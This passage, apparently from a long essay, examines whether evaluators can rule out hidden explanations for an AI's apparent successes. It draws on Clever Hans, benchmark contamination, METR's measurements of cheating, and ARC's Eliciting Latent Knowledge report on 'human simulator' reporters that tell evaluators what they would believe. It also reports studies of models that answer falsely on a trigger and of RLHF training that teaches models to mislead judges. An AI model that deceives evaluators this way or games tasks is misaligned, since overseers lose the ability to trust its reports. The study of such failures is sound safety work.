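Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2016), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, offer a theory that fits many of these results. They observe that people reason fairly well when they can see all the hypotheses and much worse when they have to come up with them. In their theory, people draw hypotheses at random from memory, with probable ones more likely to come up, and then judge how probable each is from the sample. Unlimited draws would give the answers Bayes' theorem requires, but people have limited time and attention, so they stop after a few.

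Suppose, as a simplification, that such a person's draws are independent and that the true explanation has a probability of 10% given the evidence. After three draws, there is a 73% chance (0.9^3) that the person hasn't thought of it. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 29 draws, or 149 if the explanation has a probability of 2%. Someone who stops after three or four draws will usually miss the less probable explanations, and so will treat them as having no probability.

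The theory also explains how people respond when somebody breaks a category into parts. If a person hears "a fault in the battery, the fuel system or anything else" instead of "a fault", the named examples enter the sample and the category as a whole usually seems more probable, as in the fault-tree experiments. But odd examples, such as a mouse nesting in the engine, can take the place of better ones and make the category seem less probable. Dasgupta and colleagues predicted that both effects would occur in the same task, and confirmed it in two experiments that varied how typical the named examples were.

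So a list of far-fetched ways an AI might fail could make evaluators less worried than no list at all. But the theory covers only hypotheses that a person could in principle generate. Darwin could not have recalled a new theory of heredity in 1868, even with low probability, because it was not in his memory. The laboratory results are therefore good evidence that people overlook familiar explanations, but weaker evidence about explanations that would require a new idea.

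### Clever Hans

In 1904 a horse called Hans became famous in Berlin for answering questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, a retired teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him for about four years. Hans could apparently add, work with fractions, tell the date and spell. Von Osten charged no admission, and Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, so an ordinary circus trick seemed unlikely.

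That September a commission of 13 people examined the horse. They included the psychologist Carl Stumpf, a zoo director and a circus manager, who would have known the usual ways of signalling to an animal. They reported that they had found no trick and could also rule out unintentional signals of the kinds then known. The commission was reasoning by elimination, and its qualification was honest, because it had ruled out only the signals its members could think of. Many members of the public concluded that Hans could reason.

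Stumpf's assistant Oskar Pfungst found the answer that autumn by varying what the questioner knew. He described the experiments in a book published in English as *Clever Hans* in 1911. In one, a questioner held up a card with a number for Hans to tap. Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner had seen the number and 8% of the time when the questioner had not. Hans also did badly when large blinkers kept him from seeing the questioner.

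Pfungst then watched the questioners instead of the horse. They leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof and, without meaning to, raised their heads a little when the taps reached the right number. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. Pfungst could get any number of taps by making the movements deliberately, without asking a question. He later took the horse's part in a laboratory, tapping with his hand while 25 people each thought of a number, and saw the same sort of movement in all but two of them.

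Stumpf published this explanation in December, three months after the commission's report. It is an undermining rival in the strict sense, because it predicts success on exactly the questions that people present could check, and failure on the rest. More sums from a questioner who knew the answers, however many, would not have exposed it. Pfungst needed questions with answers that nobody present knew but that he could look up afterwards. An AI system that predicts what its evaluators would conclude, known as a human simulator, would succeed for a similar reason.

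The commission had considered unintentional signals, and its qualification left room for an unfamiliar kind. But it missed that a horse could notice movements too small for an experienced observer to see. Its mistake was as much about the horse's abilities as about the list of possible explanations. Evaluators could make the same mistake about an AI that can detect patterns in their questions that they can't see.

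### A tag in the corner of the photograph

The horse gave its name to a fault in machine learning. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, studied an image classifier that recognized horses well. Its developers had trained it on a public collection of photographs in use since 2007. About a fifth of the horse photographs came from one source and had a small text tag in a corner.

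The researchers used a method that works backwards from a classifier's answer to show how much each part of the picture contributed to it. For many of the horse photographs, the tag contributed the most. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognized the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it classified the car as a horse. A neural network had about the same accuracy on horses but relied much more on the animals themselves, so nobody could have told from the scores that the two systems worked differently.

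The classifier is an older system, and researchers now know to look for faults like this one, but it is still a useful example because of how it passed its test. Its developers had set aside photographs it had never seen, which is the standard protection against memorization. But those photographs came from the same collection and had the same tags. Good results on a random sample of them support the conclusion that the classifier will do well on others from the collection, but don't show whether it can find a horse in a photograph from anywhere else.

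The same group first described the tag in 2016, nine years after the collection came out. Nobody needed a new concept to understand it, and anyone who opened enough of the photographs could have seen it. People apparently had no reason to look, since the scores were what they would expect from a classifier that recognized horses.

### Problems the models had already seen

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from public software projects, was for a time the most widely quoted test of how well AI systems write code. To solve a problem, a system has to change the software so that it passes a set of automatic tests. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after professional developers had screened an earlier version to remove problems with unfair tests. AI companies then presented their rising scores as evidence of improving ability.

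On 23 February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The auditors also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

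The two faults can reinforce each other, even though having seen the problems raises a model's score and unfair tests lower it. An unfair test may accept the published solution and reject a different one that works equally well. A model that has memorized the published solution then passes, while one that solves the problem from scratch may fail. So success on these problems can be evidence of memorization rather than skill, and the model that has memorized the most may get the best score.

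It took 18 months for OpenAI to withdraw its support, even though evaluators had worried about leaked test problems for years. They had thought of the rival explanation but gave it too little weight, or didn't check how far it applied. The 2024 screening looked specifically for unfair tests but missed many. Because the auditors selected problems that models often failed, they were more likely to find tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient. Tests that accept wrong solutions would mostly be among the problems that models pass.

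### When evaluators expect cheating

METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. In June 2026 METR published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that ranged from 11.3 hours, if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, to over 270 hours, if they counted as successes. Cheating here means getting credit for a task without doing it in the intended way.

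The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR said the figures were not robust. It had already warned that its tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours, so part of the range reflects a shortage of long tasks. Somebody who saw only the successes would have concluded that the model could do tasks that take a person more than a month of full-time work. The evaluators avoided this mistake because they checked for cheating before publishing.

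Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on METR having recognized the cheating. Any attempts in which the model cheated unnoticed count as successes under every scoring method. The range shows how much the known rival explanation matters but leaves out any unknown ones, so 11.3 hours is not a guaranteed minimum.

ARC Prize, a foundation that sets reasoning tests for AI, also anticipated a rival explanation: a high score on its ARC-AGI-3 test could be partly due to the software a model needs to play. The test consists of game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. The software, called a harness, passes the model the state of the game and manages what it can remember.

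When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published results with two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for every company's model, and 99.9% with one that uses memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The model was the same, so the difference of 37 percentage points must come from the harness, or from how well the model works with it. ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models, while OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test.

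Neither score is wrong. Someone who will use Astra with OpenAI's own software may care more about the higher one, while someone who wants to know whether the model itself has improved needs the lower one. ARC Prize had thought of the rival explanation in advance, so readers could see on the day of the release how much it mattered, whereas the problem with the tagged photographs was discovered years later. But the comparison tests only this rival explanation. If both harnesses gave the model some other unintended help, both scores would be too high.

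### Explanations that nobody found

These cases support a more limited conclusion than Stanford's. In most of them, people already knew the general kind of explanation they missed. Trainers knew about signals to animals, and programmers knew that test problems can leak. Clever Hans comes closest to an explanation that nobody had conceived, but even there the commission had considered something similar. People usually missed the explanation because a good result gave them no reason to keep looking. They would miss an unconceived explanation for the same reason, but these cases don't show how often such explanations exist.

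These cases also can't show how often people explain a success wrongly. They include only alternative explanations that somebody found, because the others left no record. Successes that people explained correctly from the start rarely become famous, so Ruhmkorff's sampling objection to Stanford applies here as well. The delays of three months, nine years and 18 months are misleading because they also come only from explanations that were found. An explanation that takes 30 years to find can't yet have turned up for an AI system released in 2024.

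Experiments avoid some of this, because the researchers know at least part of what there is to find. Auditors can do the same for AI by planting a flaw and counting how many people miss it. But even in the laboratory, the complete list is partly guesswork. Mehle's participants together named 17.8 possible causes per car problem, and he used a mathematical model to estimate that there were about 21.5. Any such estimate has to infer the number of unnamed causes from the ones people named. It can account for causes that people missed by chance, but not for those they all missed because they shared a mistaken assumption about how cars work.

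## An explanation of AI success that passes every check

Clever Hans could answer a question only when somebody he could see knew the answer. An AI could similarly depend on its evaluators, by predicting what they would conclude and telling them that. Its answers would be right whenever the evaluators could check them, because a careful check normally leads to the truth, but on all other questions it would give them their own best guess.

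*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes such a system in detail. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to keep powerful AI systems safe, published the report. Christiano and colleagues wanted a way to train an AI to report what it knows, even when that knowledge is latent, meaning hidden from the people asking.

### The vault and the reporter

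"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a vault that holds a diamond and has a camera and many anti-theft devices. The devices are too complicated for the owners to operate, so an AI runs them. The main part of the AI is a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and calculates what the camera will show next. The AI tests many sequences with the predictor and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

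But the footage can look good even when the diamond is gone. Some sequences might let a thief swap it for a fake or put a picture in front of the camera. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of the possible sequences keep the diamond safe, while 160 lose it but leave a convincing image of it on camera. People watching the predicted footage would approve all 200, so one picked at random would have only a 20% chance of protecting the diamond. Extra cameras would help until the AI found sequences that looked good on those too.

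The predictor's calculations must reflect the swap somehow, or it couldn't correctly predict what a tampered camera will show. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions in ordinary language. If the owners asked whether the diamond was still on its pedestal and the reporter answered "no", they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

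People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves. For instance, they could let a weak AI operate the vault, so that anyone can follow what happens and notice any tampering. They would reward the reporter for correct answers, and then have to hope that it keeps answering correctly when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow.

### Two reporters with the same score

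This training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's calculations that corresponds to the question and puts it into words. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator looks for the diamond's location and reports whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that belief.

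For a question q, let t(q) be the true answer, m(q) the answer that the predictor's calculations support, and h(q) the answer that the evaluators would reach. The direct translator answers m(q) and the human simulator answers h(q). Let C be the set of questions that evaluators can check. If both the evaluators and the predictor get these right, then

m(q) = h(q) = t(q) for every q in C.

Both reporters score 100% on questions from C, however many the evaluators ask. The record is equally probable under either explanation, so the evaluators' confidence has the same kind of ceiling as in the earlier calculations. Outside C, the reporters disagree wherever m(q) and h(q) differ. For example, after a theft that leaves no trace on camera, m(q) is "gone" and h(q) is "safe".

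A human simulator can be right about unchecked questions. If the evaluators would guess correctly 70% of the time, so will the simulator, but they learn nothing by asking it. In the vault the evaluators do worse, because the AI is searching for plans that people approve of, and that search also finds plans that people approve of by mistake.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a more ordinary example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. An engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and developers train an AI on the labels. Even if every label is right, the AI may learn to predict either whether code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct. The two predictions will differ when code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

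Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator doesn't have to be a person. For example, a system trained only to satisfy the proof checker Lean would learn to produce whatever Lean accepts, whether or not the formal statement matched the original problem.

### When the checks contain errors

Suppose that misleading footage causes the evaluators to mislabel 5% of 1,000 training answers. The direct translator gives the true answer every time (assuming the predictor is right), and the evaluators mark 50 of those answers wrong, so it scores 95%. The human simulator gives the evaluators' own answer every time, including their 50 mistakes, and scores 100%. Training favours the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter, because it scores higher. More data of the same quality increases the number of answers separating the two, from 50 in 1,000 to 50,000 in a million.

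The size of the effect depends on whether the mistakes are predictable. If the evaluators had pressed the wrong key 50 times at random, the human simulator couldn't predict when, and both reporters would score 95%. If misleading footage caused 30 of the mistakes and random key presses caused 20, the human simulator would score 98%. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that if evaluators make mistakes that a system can learn to predict, any system that gets the highest possible score from them is an evaluation simulator. The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified are mistakes of this kind, because a test that rejects a correct program will reject it every time.

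Christiano and colleagues think developers could deal with such errors. Evaluators could choose to penalize an answer only when they are confident another answer is better. A second AI could point out ways they may have been fooled, so that they leave doubtful cases out of the training data. Developers could also look for the few training answers that most influence how the reporter handles confusing situations, and relabel or remove them.

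The tolerance for error may be very small, though. A reporter that could learn from 10,000 answers would need an error rate well below one in 10,000. Christiano and colleagues also discuss a rate of one in a billion, in case developers want to collect a billion answers without a mistake. They think this might be possible with enough care, since evaluators can skip any question they aren't sure about. But evaluators will only skip a question if they suspect they might be wrong, and a really good deception wouldn't make them suspicious.

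### Proposals and counterexamples

Most of *Eliciting latent knowledge* assumes perfect labels and asks how to make training favour the direct translator. Its method is a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a possible situation in which this training would produce a bad reporter. The builder can argue that the situation is impossible or that the training would work there. If the builder can't do either, the proposal fails and the builder needs a new one.

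The breaker can use an unlikely situation as long as it is possible and the failure in it is clear. The AI must understand the question and give a plainly wrong answer even though its own calculations contain the right one. Christiano and colleagues use this strict standard because they want a method that keeps working however capable AI becomes. They also say they can test many proposals on paper in the time one experiment would take.

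One of their early proposals resembles Pfungst's experiments with Clever Hans, because someone other than the observer knows the answer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool another person who is watching, and then labels what happened. If the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, the operator might think of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploit number 9. The observer might think of 12, 17 and 90, find no sign that anyone has used them, and conclude that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer would give the wrong answer and lose marks.

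The breaker replies that training could instead produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, one who checks for all 100 weaknesses. This reporter passes every test the operator can devise, but fails when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows. The operator can expose a reporter that simulates a less thorough observer by testing for weaknesses that observer overlooked, but can't test for a weakness nobody has conceived of.

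The builder then proposes using AI assistants to speed up science, so that people come to understand whatever the vault's AI has learned. The breaker replies that training a predictor may cost much less than acquiring the same knowledge through any process people can follow. For example, a future version of AlphaFold that only predicts how proteins fold might cost far less to train than a system that can also explain why. With the same budget, developers would then get a predictor that has learned things no one can explain to them.

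A proposal that survives the game is like a theory with no known rival, so its survival means little unless the breakers were good at finding counterexamples. A prize contest provides a little evidence about how widely people search in this area. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that ARC offered prizes for new proposals in early 2022, received 197, and paid $274,000 for 56 of them. Some contained ideas or counterexamples new to ARC, but most took approaches it had already considered, and ARC said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. There may be only a few promising approaches, though the entrants had probably all read the same report. In the Oklahoma experiments too, extra people soon stopped adding much to a pooled list.

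The game is also much harder for the builder than for the breaker. A counterexample shows only that a proposal could fail, and that failure may not occur in any system people are likely to build. The long list of defeated proposals is therefore weak evidence that real AI systems are human simulators.

### Penalizing the human simulator

If the two reporters answer every training question equally well, developers could still favour one by penalizing some feature of the other. Training would then look for the reporter r with the lowest value of

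E(r) + λP(r),

where E(r) is the number of training answers marked wrong, P(r) is the penalty and λ is how much weight it gets. With perfect labels, the reporter with the smaller penalty wins. With the 50 predictable errors from before, the direct translator wins only if its advantage in the penalty term is worth more than 50 wrong answers.

One candidate for P is complexity. A direct translator may be simpler than a human simulator when the predictor is small, because it needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's calculations, while the simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about the world. The translator's rules may grow with the predictor, though, while the human model stays the same size. If the predictor describes the world in terms of atoms, or something stranger, the rule for finding a person in its calculations could be enormously long.

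Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. People living in that world would see objects that drift, flicker or stay still, and would learn how each kind behaves. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, while the human simulator has to store only how the objects behave. Storing the behavior takes relatively less space as the objects get bigger, so with large enough objects the human simulator is simpler.

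Developers could penalize computing time instead. A human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning, while a direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. The breaker replies that finding anything in a huge predictor may also be slow, and that the human reasoning needed for the training questions may be fairly easy. Christiano and colleagues find this exchange more hopeful than the others because they can't rule out that some set of training questions would be hard enough to give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

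Another idea is to penalize a reporter for relying on results that the predictor calculates late, because the predictor calculates that a thief has taken the diamond before it calculates what the camera will show at the end. In the counterexample, a robber first rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can determine either the truth or what people will believe therefore finishes early and answers "safe".

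Evaluators could also compare the reporter's answers across situations and penalize inconsistency. Sam Marks, one of the prizewinners, proposed a version of this. In a series of thefts, a robber might cover the camera with a false picture, taking one second the first time, half a second the next, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the picture goes up between two frames of the video. A direct translator gives much the same answer about the ninth and tenth attempts, since nearly the same thing happened in both, while a human simulator switches abruptly from "gone" to "safe".

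To use this, developers need a way to tell when two situations are nearly the same, and the obvious way is to compare the predictor's internal states. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the internal state but completely changes the situation it describes, so even an honest reporter would look inconsistent.

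One objection to consistency checks in general is that a bad reporter could predict both the checks and the evaluators' beliefs, and make up stories that fit both. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such stories always exist, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to establish the truth. But finding the stories might take more computation than reporting honestly, and Christiano and colleagues describe their own argument against consistency checks as far from watertight.

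None of the proposals worked in the worst case, but the researchers weren't discouraged. They wrote that they no longer knew whether the problem had a fundamental difficulty or only a series of technical ones. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. The researchers hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022.

### A proof about training on behaviour

In 2026 Friedl and colleagues replaced part of the game with a theorem. The theorem assumes that evaluators make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, and that the training method does not favor one system over another if both do equally well in training. Under these assumptions, the method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. They define an honest system as one that always gives the answer most probable under its own model of the world.

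The theorem doesn't rely on a breaker's imagination, because it covers every method that judges a system only by its behaviour, including methods nobody has thought of yet. Better training questions avoid this result only if they leave no situation in which the evaluators would be fooled. Friedl and colleagues even make the problem easier than it might be by assuming that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables.

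However, the theorem depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. If a method doesn't favor either of two systems, it isn't surprising that it could produce either. Real training methods are more likely to produce some solutions than others when the scores are equal, even without an added penalty. The theorem doesn't show which solutions are more likely or by how much, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine a system's internal calculations.

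### Which reporter is easier to learn?

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* says that training an AI on flawless answers doesn't favor the truth over what its questioner believes, so which one the AI learns to report might as well be a coin flip. This probably overstates the problem, because training changes a network in many small steps, which reach some solutions more easily than others. So a person who trusts an AI's unchecked answers can reply that direct translation is easier to learn.

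The reply is plausible. The predictor has to model what is going on to predict anything, and Christiano and colleagues say that putting this into words may be the most natural way to answer a question. Their Game of Life example needs very large objects before the human simulator becomes simpler, and they admit that adding layer upon layer between human concepts and the predictor's isn't very realistic.

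But the human simulator may not need much extra computation either. A predictor of a world full of people needs a good model of what people believe, and the reporter could reuse it. This applies especially to language models, which learn from text people wrote. That text is evidence of what is true, but it more directly records what people think is true. On many subjects the two are so similar that a model could learn either one and make the same predictions.

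A real system could also do some of each. One prize proposal would have a second model compress the predictor's internal state before the reporter used it. ARC expected the best compressor in practice to use something like translation in some places and something like human imitation in others. If a reporter did the same, evaluators would have to know which kind of answer they were getting for each question.

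Evaluators can get one clue by writing down their own conclusion before they see the AI's. A human simulator only gives answers they would have reached from the same evidence, so if the AI contradicts their conclusion and is later proved right, it wasn't simulating them on that question. It might still have been simulating someone better informed, like the observer who checks all 100 weaknesses, so the clue is strongest when no expert would have reached the AI's answer.

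### Experiments with weaker teachers

Researchers can't score an AI on questions that nobody can answer, but they can train it on answers from a teacher that knows less than they do and see whether it copies the teacher's mistakes. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a small language model about as capable as GPT-2, which was four years older than GPT-4. A model that copied the teacher perfectly would have done no better than the teacher. GPT-4 did better, and it came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks when the training method encouraged it to stick to its own confident answers. It improved on its teacher much less at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

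This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the label-error example. The teacher made many mistakes, so copying it exactly would have scored best in training, but GPT-4 didn't learn to copy all of them. The researchers warned that the comparison may be too favourable. GPT-4 had little exposure to the mistakes of much weaker models, while a future system will have been trained on an enormous amount of text containing human mistakes, which may be much easier for it to imitate.

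Average scores in such experiments can also mislead. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 hard yes-or-no questions, and the evaluators would have been right about 900 of them. A human simulator scores 90%, and so does a direct translator whose predictor is wrong on a tenth of the questions. But of the 100 questions that the evaluators would get wrong, the human simulator gets none right, while the direct translator gets about 90 right. A good overall score on hard questions is weak evidence of translation unless the researchers separately report the score on questions the evaluators would get wrong.

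In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024) looked for the truth inside models that give false answers. They trained models on 12 sets of questions to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then applied probes, which are simple formulas that read an answer off a model's internal activity. The probes, especially those on the network's middle layers, usually found the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one. So, as in the story of the vault, a model can compute the truth internally and still give a false answer. But the researchers had added these errors by further training a model that could already answer the questions. It may be harder to find the truth in a system that has given its evaluators' opinions from the start.

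If models already represent truth clearly, developers might be able to train them without human labels, and so without human mistakes to copy. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports an attempt with a version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The method trains a model on its own labels and favours labels that all seem to reflect a single concept. The resulting assistant scored about as well on average as one trained on the human labels used for commercial products. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

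That is good evidence that models have learned something close to correctness without evaluators spelling it out. It is less clear that the concept is truth. "What a well-informed person would say" is also a single concept, and labels based on it would be right on nearly every question a researcher could score. The weaker results in mathematics and code are a little worrying, because answers in those subjects can be wrong even when people find them convincing, but the method may have done worse there for other reasons.

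More recent tests are less encouraging. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test datasets make these methods look better than they are. In those datasets, truth is the most prominent difference between answers, true and false answers are equally common, and every question has an answer that the model can give. Real questions often lack all three features. For example, answers to a question about economic policy may differ more obviously in their politics than in their accuracy.

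Canavan and colleagues built collections that each lacked one of these features. They tested standard methods that use no labels and methods that train a model on easy questions in the hope that it will generalize to hard ones, as the vault's owners would have to. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining methods only partly made up for the losses. The challenge with a more prominent feature matters most for the human simulator, because what people would believe could be such a feature. Some models also behave differently when they recognize a test, so even a method that passed all three challenges might not work as well on the questions people want answered.

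## Whether judges of a superhuman AI are worse placed than past scientists

The human simulator is a rival explanation that people have already thought of. How many others they have missed depends partly on how well they can search. By several of Dellsén's criteria, such as the difficulty of the subject and the time available, evaluators of a superhuman AI look worse placed than past scientists. But they can do things to an AI that no physicist can do to nature, and they may not need to find as much.

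### Explanations that need new concepts

In a passage that Muntean quotes, Stanford expects future scientists to regard some of the alternatives we haven't conceived as "a necessary precondition for conceiving of or even understanding" their own later theories. Darwin, for example, would have needed the idea of a gene before he could suggest that cells differ because different genes are active in them. A larger group of Victorian biologists working harder on the same problem might still not have thought of this explanation.

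In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a similar gap between people and an AI. He calls an AI cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A strong chess program's play is uncontainable for a novice, who can't imagine every move it might make. Outside the game the program is containable, because the novice knows that it won't reach out and knock over the pieces. An AI can be uncontainable without being more intelligent than people overall, if it searches possibilities that people find hard to think about.

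In the strong form, the AI relies on facts that people don't know, so they wouldn't recognize its strategy as a good one even if they saw it in advance. Yudkowsky's example is an eleventh-century person who wants to cool a house and sees a sketch of an air conditioner. They would have no reason to expect it to work. *Strong uncontainability* adds that they would first have to learn how pressure affects temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

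One argument for expecting a superhuman AI to find strategies its judges haven't imagined resembles the New Induction. People in the tenth century couldn't have foreseen the technology of the twentieth, and it would be surprising if ours were the first generation to know all the laws that matter. The main argument against is that people understand some subjects well enough to rule out even strategies they haven't imagined. Chemists know that no reagent will turn lead into gold, however intelligent the person or machine using it. Muntean similarly argues that if scientists expect two theories to fit together, evidence about one can rule out alternatives to the other, including alternatives nobody has conceived.

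Evaluators have a few constraints of this kind. An AI can't have memorized an answer that didn't exist when its training ended, so a good score on later discoveries can't be due to answers leaking into training, even by a route no one has thought of. But such constraints mostly limit what information a system could have had, and people know much less about what a large neural network can do with the information it has.

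Yudkowsky is writing about what an AI might do, though, and evaluators need to explain why its checked claims were right, which can be much easier. The AI in the story of the vault may describe the world in terms that no human has, but the explanation "it tells people what they would conclude anyway" needs only familiar ideas. Explaining Clever Hans didn't require new concepts either. So a lack of concepts is probably a smaller obstacle to thinking of undermining rivals than it was to thinking of relativity.

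Not understanding a superhuman AI is a bigger obstacle to judging how probable rival explanations of its behavior are than to thinking of them. Whether training produces a direct translator or a human simulator may depend on how the AI represents the world, and evaluators who can't understand that representation can't easily tell which is simpler to learn. They may then name the right explanation and still greatly underestimate its probability.

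### Acting before anyone finds the mistake

Biologists replaced pangenesis within about three decades, and Darwin's error did little harm because hardly anyone needed to act on the theory. A manufacturer that switches to an alloy because an AI recommends it may not have that long to find a mistake before it does harm. People did act on some older theories, though, and physicians treated patients according to the theory of humours for centuries. Acting on a claim is also sometimes a way of testing it. If the alloy cracks in a trial batch, the manufacturer learns of the AI's mistake at little expense. That doesn't help with a claim that a store of nuclear waste will stay sealed for 10,000 years, or with a claim that would lead to disaster if it were wrong.

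Evaluators also have less time. Physicists have had more than a century to study the photon, but a leading AI model may have a stronger successor within months. Suppose evaluators have reached the ceiling from the earlier calculations, where the odds of reliability are 6 to 1, and have a 20% chance each year of finding a missing explanation if there is one. If they search for a year and find nothing, the odds become 6 to 0.8 and the probability of reliability is 88.2%. After ten years of finding nothing, the chance that they would still have missed an existing explanation is 0.8^10, or about 11%, and the probability of reliability rises to 98.2%.

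For many known problems, successive AI models are similar enough that evaluators don't have to start again with each one. Anyone who has learned to worry about leaked test questions can apply that lesson to every later model. This stops being true when a new model differs in a relevant way, for instance by becoming able to recognize when it is being tested.

The community objection to Stanford relied on many scientists working on the same theory. Thousands of people study AI systems, but few of them may look at any one claim. In the second round of First Proof, two or three mathematicians refereed each AI-written proof, according to *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026). They found mistakes in 13 of 16 proofs, not counting those from one system that made many errors.

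Better systems would make fewer errors but give people more to read. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, 99 of them correct. Mathematicians have learned from experience which human authors and papers to be suspicious of. That experience doesn't help when every paper comes from the same source, so readers would have to treat all 100 with equal suspicion. With two or three referees per paper, finding the one bad paper would take 200 to 300 reports a day.

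### Tests nobody has thought of

Stanford's argument concerns theories that scientists failed to conceive. Rowbottom (2016), in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, points out that scientists also fail to conceive of experiments, methods and instruments. Henry Cavendish measured the density of the earth in 1798, more than seventy years after Newton's death, using a torsion balance, which detects tiny forces by the twisting of a wire. Blind trials need no apparatus, and people could arguably have thought of them centuries earlier, but the first recorded one took place in the late eighteenth century, when a royal commission investigated a supposed healing force called animal magnetism.

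Scientists can also conceive of a test decades before anyone carries it out. The physicist Leonard Schiff proposed in 1960 that a gyroscope in orbit could test general relativity. The satellite launched more than forty years later, and its final results appeared in 2011.

A theory's success can discourage people from looking for better tests. Rowbottom quotes an oceanographer who says that Newton's theory of gravity explained so much about the tides that eighteenth-century British scientists saw little point in studying them further. They assumed they knew every kind of factor that mattered, but they didn't yet know about Kelvin waves, which travel along coasts and affect the tides. This resembles the laboratory finding that people mostly look for new hypotheses when the data contradict their old ones.

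Rowbottom adds that a new theory can change what people take their evidence to be. He imagines archaeologists who find an ancient civilization's pictures, take them to show ducks, and conclude that ducks were sacred. Then someone discovers the remains of an unknown animal, the rabbit, and the pictures could equally show rabbits. People's view of the evidence changed in a similar way when Bloom explained that GPT-5's ten solutions to Erdős problems already existed.

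For AI, the lack of a test may matter more than the lack of an explanation. People have known about the human simulator for years, but they still have no accepted way to distinguish it from a direct translator on questions they can't check. Conversely, a good test can expose an error before anyone understands it, as Pfungst's did with Clever Hans. The blind trial was already more than a century old by then, and without it the commission's conclusion might have stood for much longer.

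Rowbottom also gives a version of Stanford's argument that doesn't need the New Induction. Evidence can show that a theory does better than its known competitors. To conclude that the theory is probably true, we must also assume that competitors no one has thought of wouldn't change the result much, and Rowbottom asks what justifies that assumption. This version can be applied to superhuman AI even though evaluators have no long history of judging such systems from which to estimate a failure rate. But without that rate, they can't use the argument to work out how far to lower their confidence.

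### How people do against stronger or more persuasive systems

Most experiments in this area measure whether people notice wrong answers, not whether they can think of another explanation for the right ones. A programmer can find a bug without knowing why the AI wrote it, and Bloom explained GPT-5's ten successes without finding an error in any of the solutions. But evaluators who don't notice wrong answers have no contradictory data to make them look for another explanation.

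In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers train a model to win human approval. They used small models that are very weak by today's standards. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. They rewarded the first for answers that an automatic imitation of human judges would approve. They rewarded the second for passing the two simplest tests available, because a trial run had shown that people mostly check programs with simple tests.

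The researchers then asked 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering, and ten students who could program, to judge outputs from before and after the training. These judges had three minutes for each question about a passage and ten minutes for each program.

| Task and source of the reward | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
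|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

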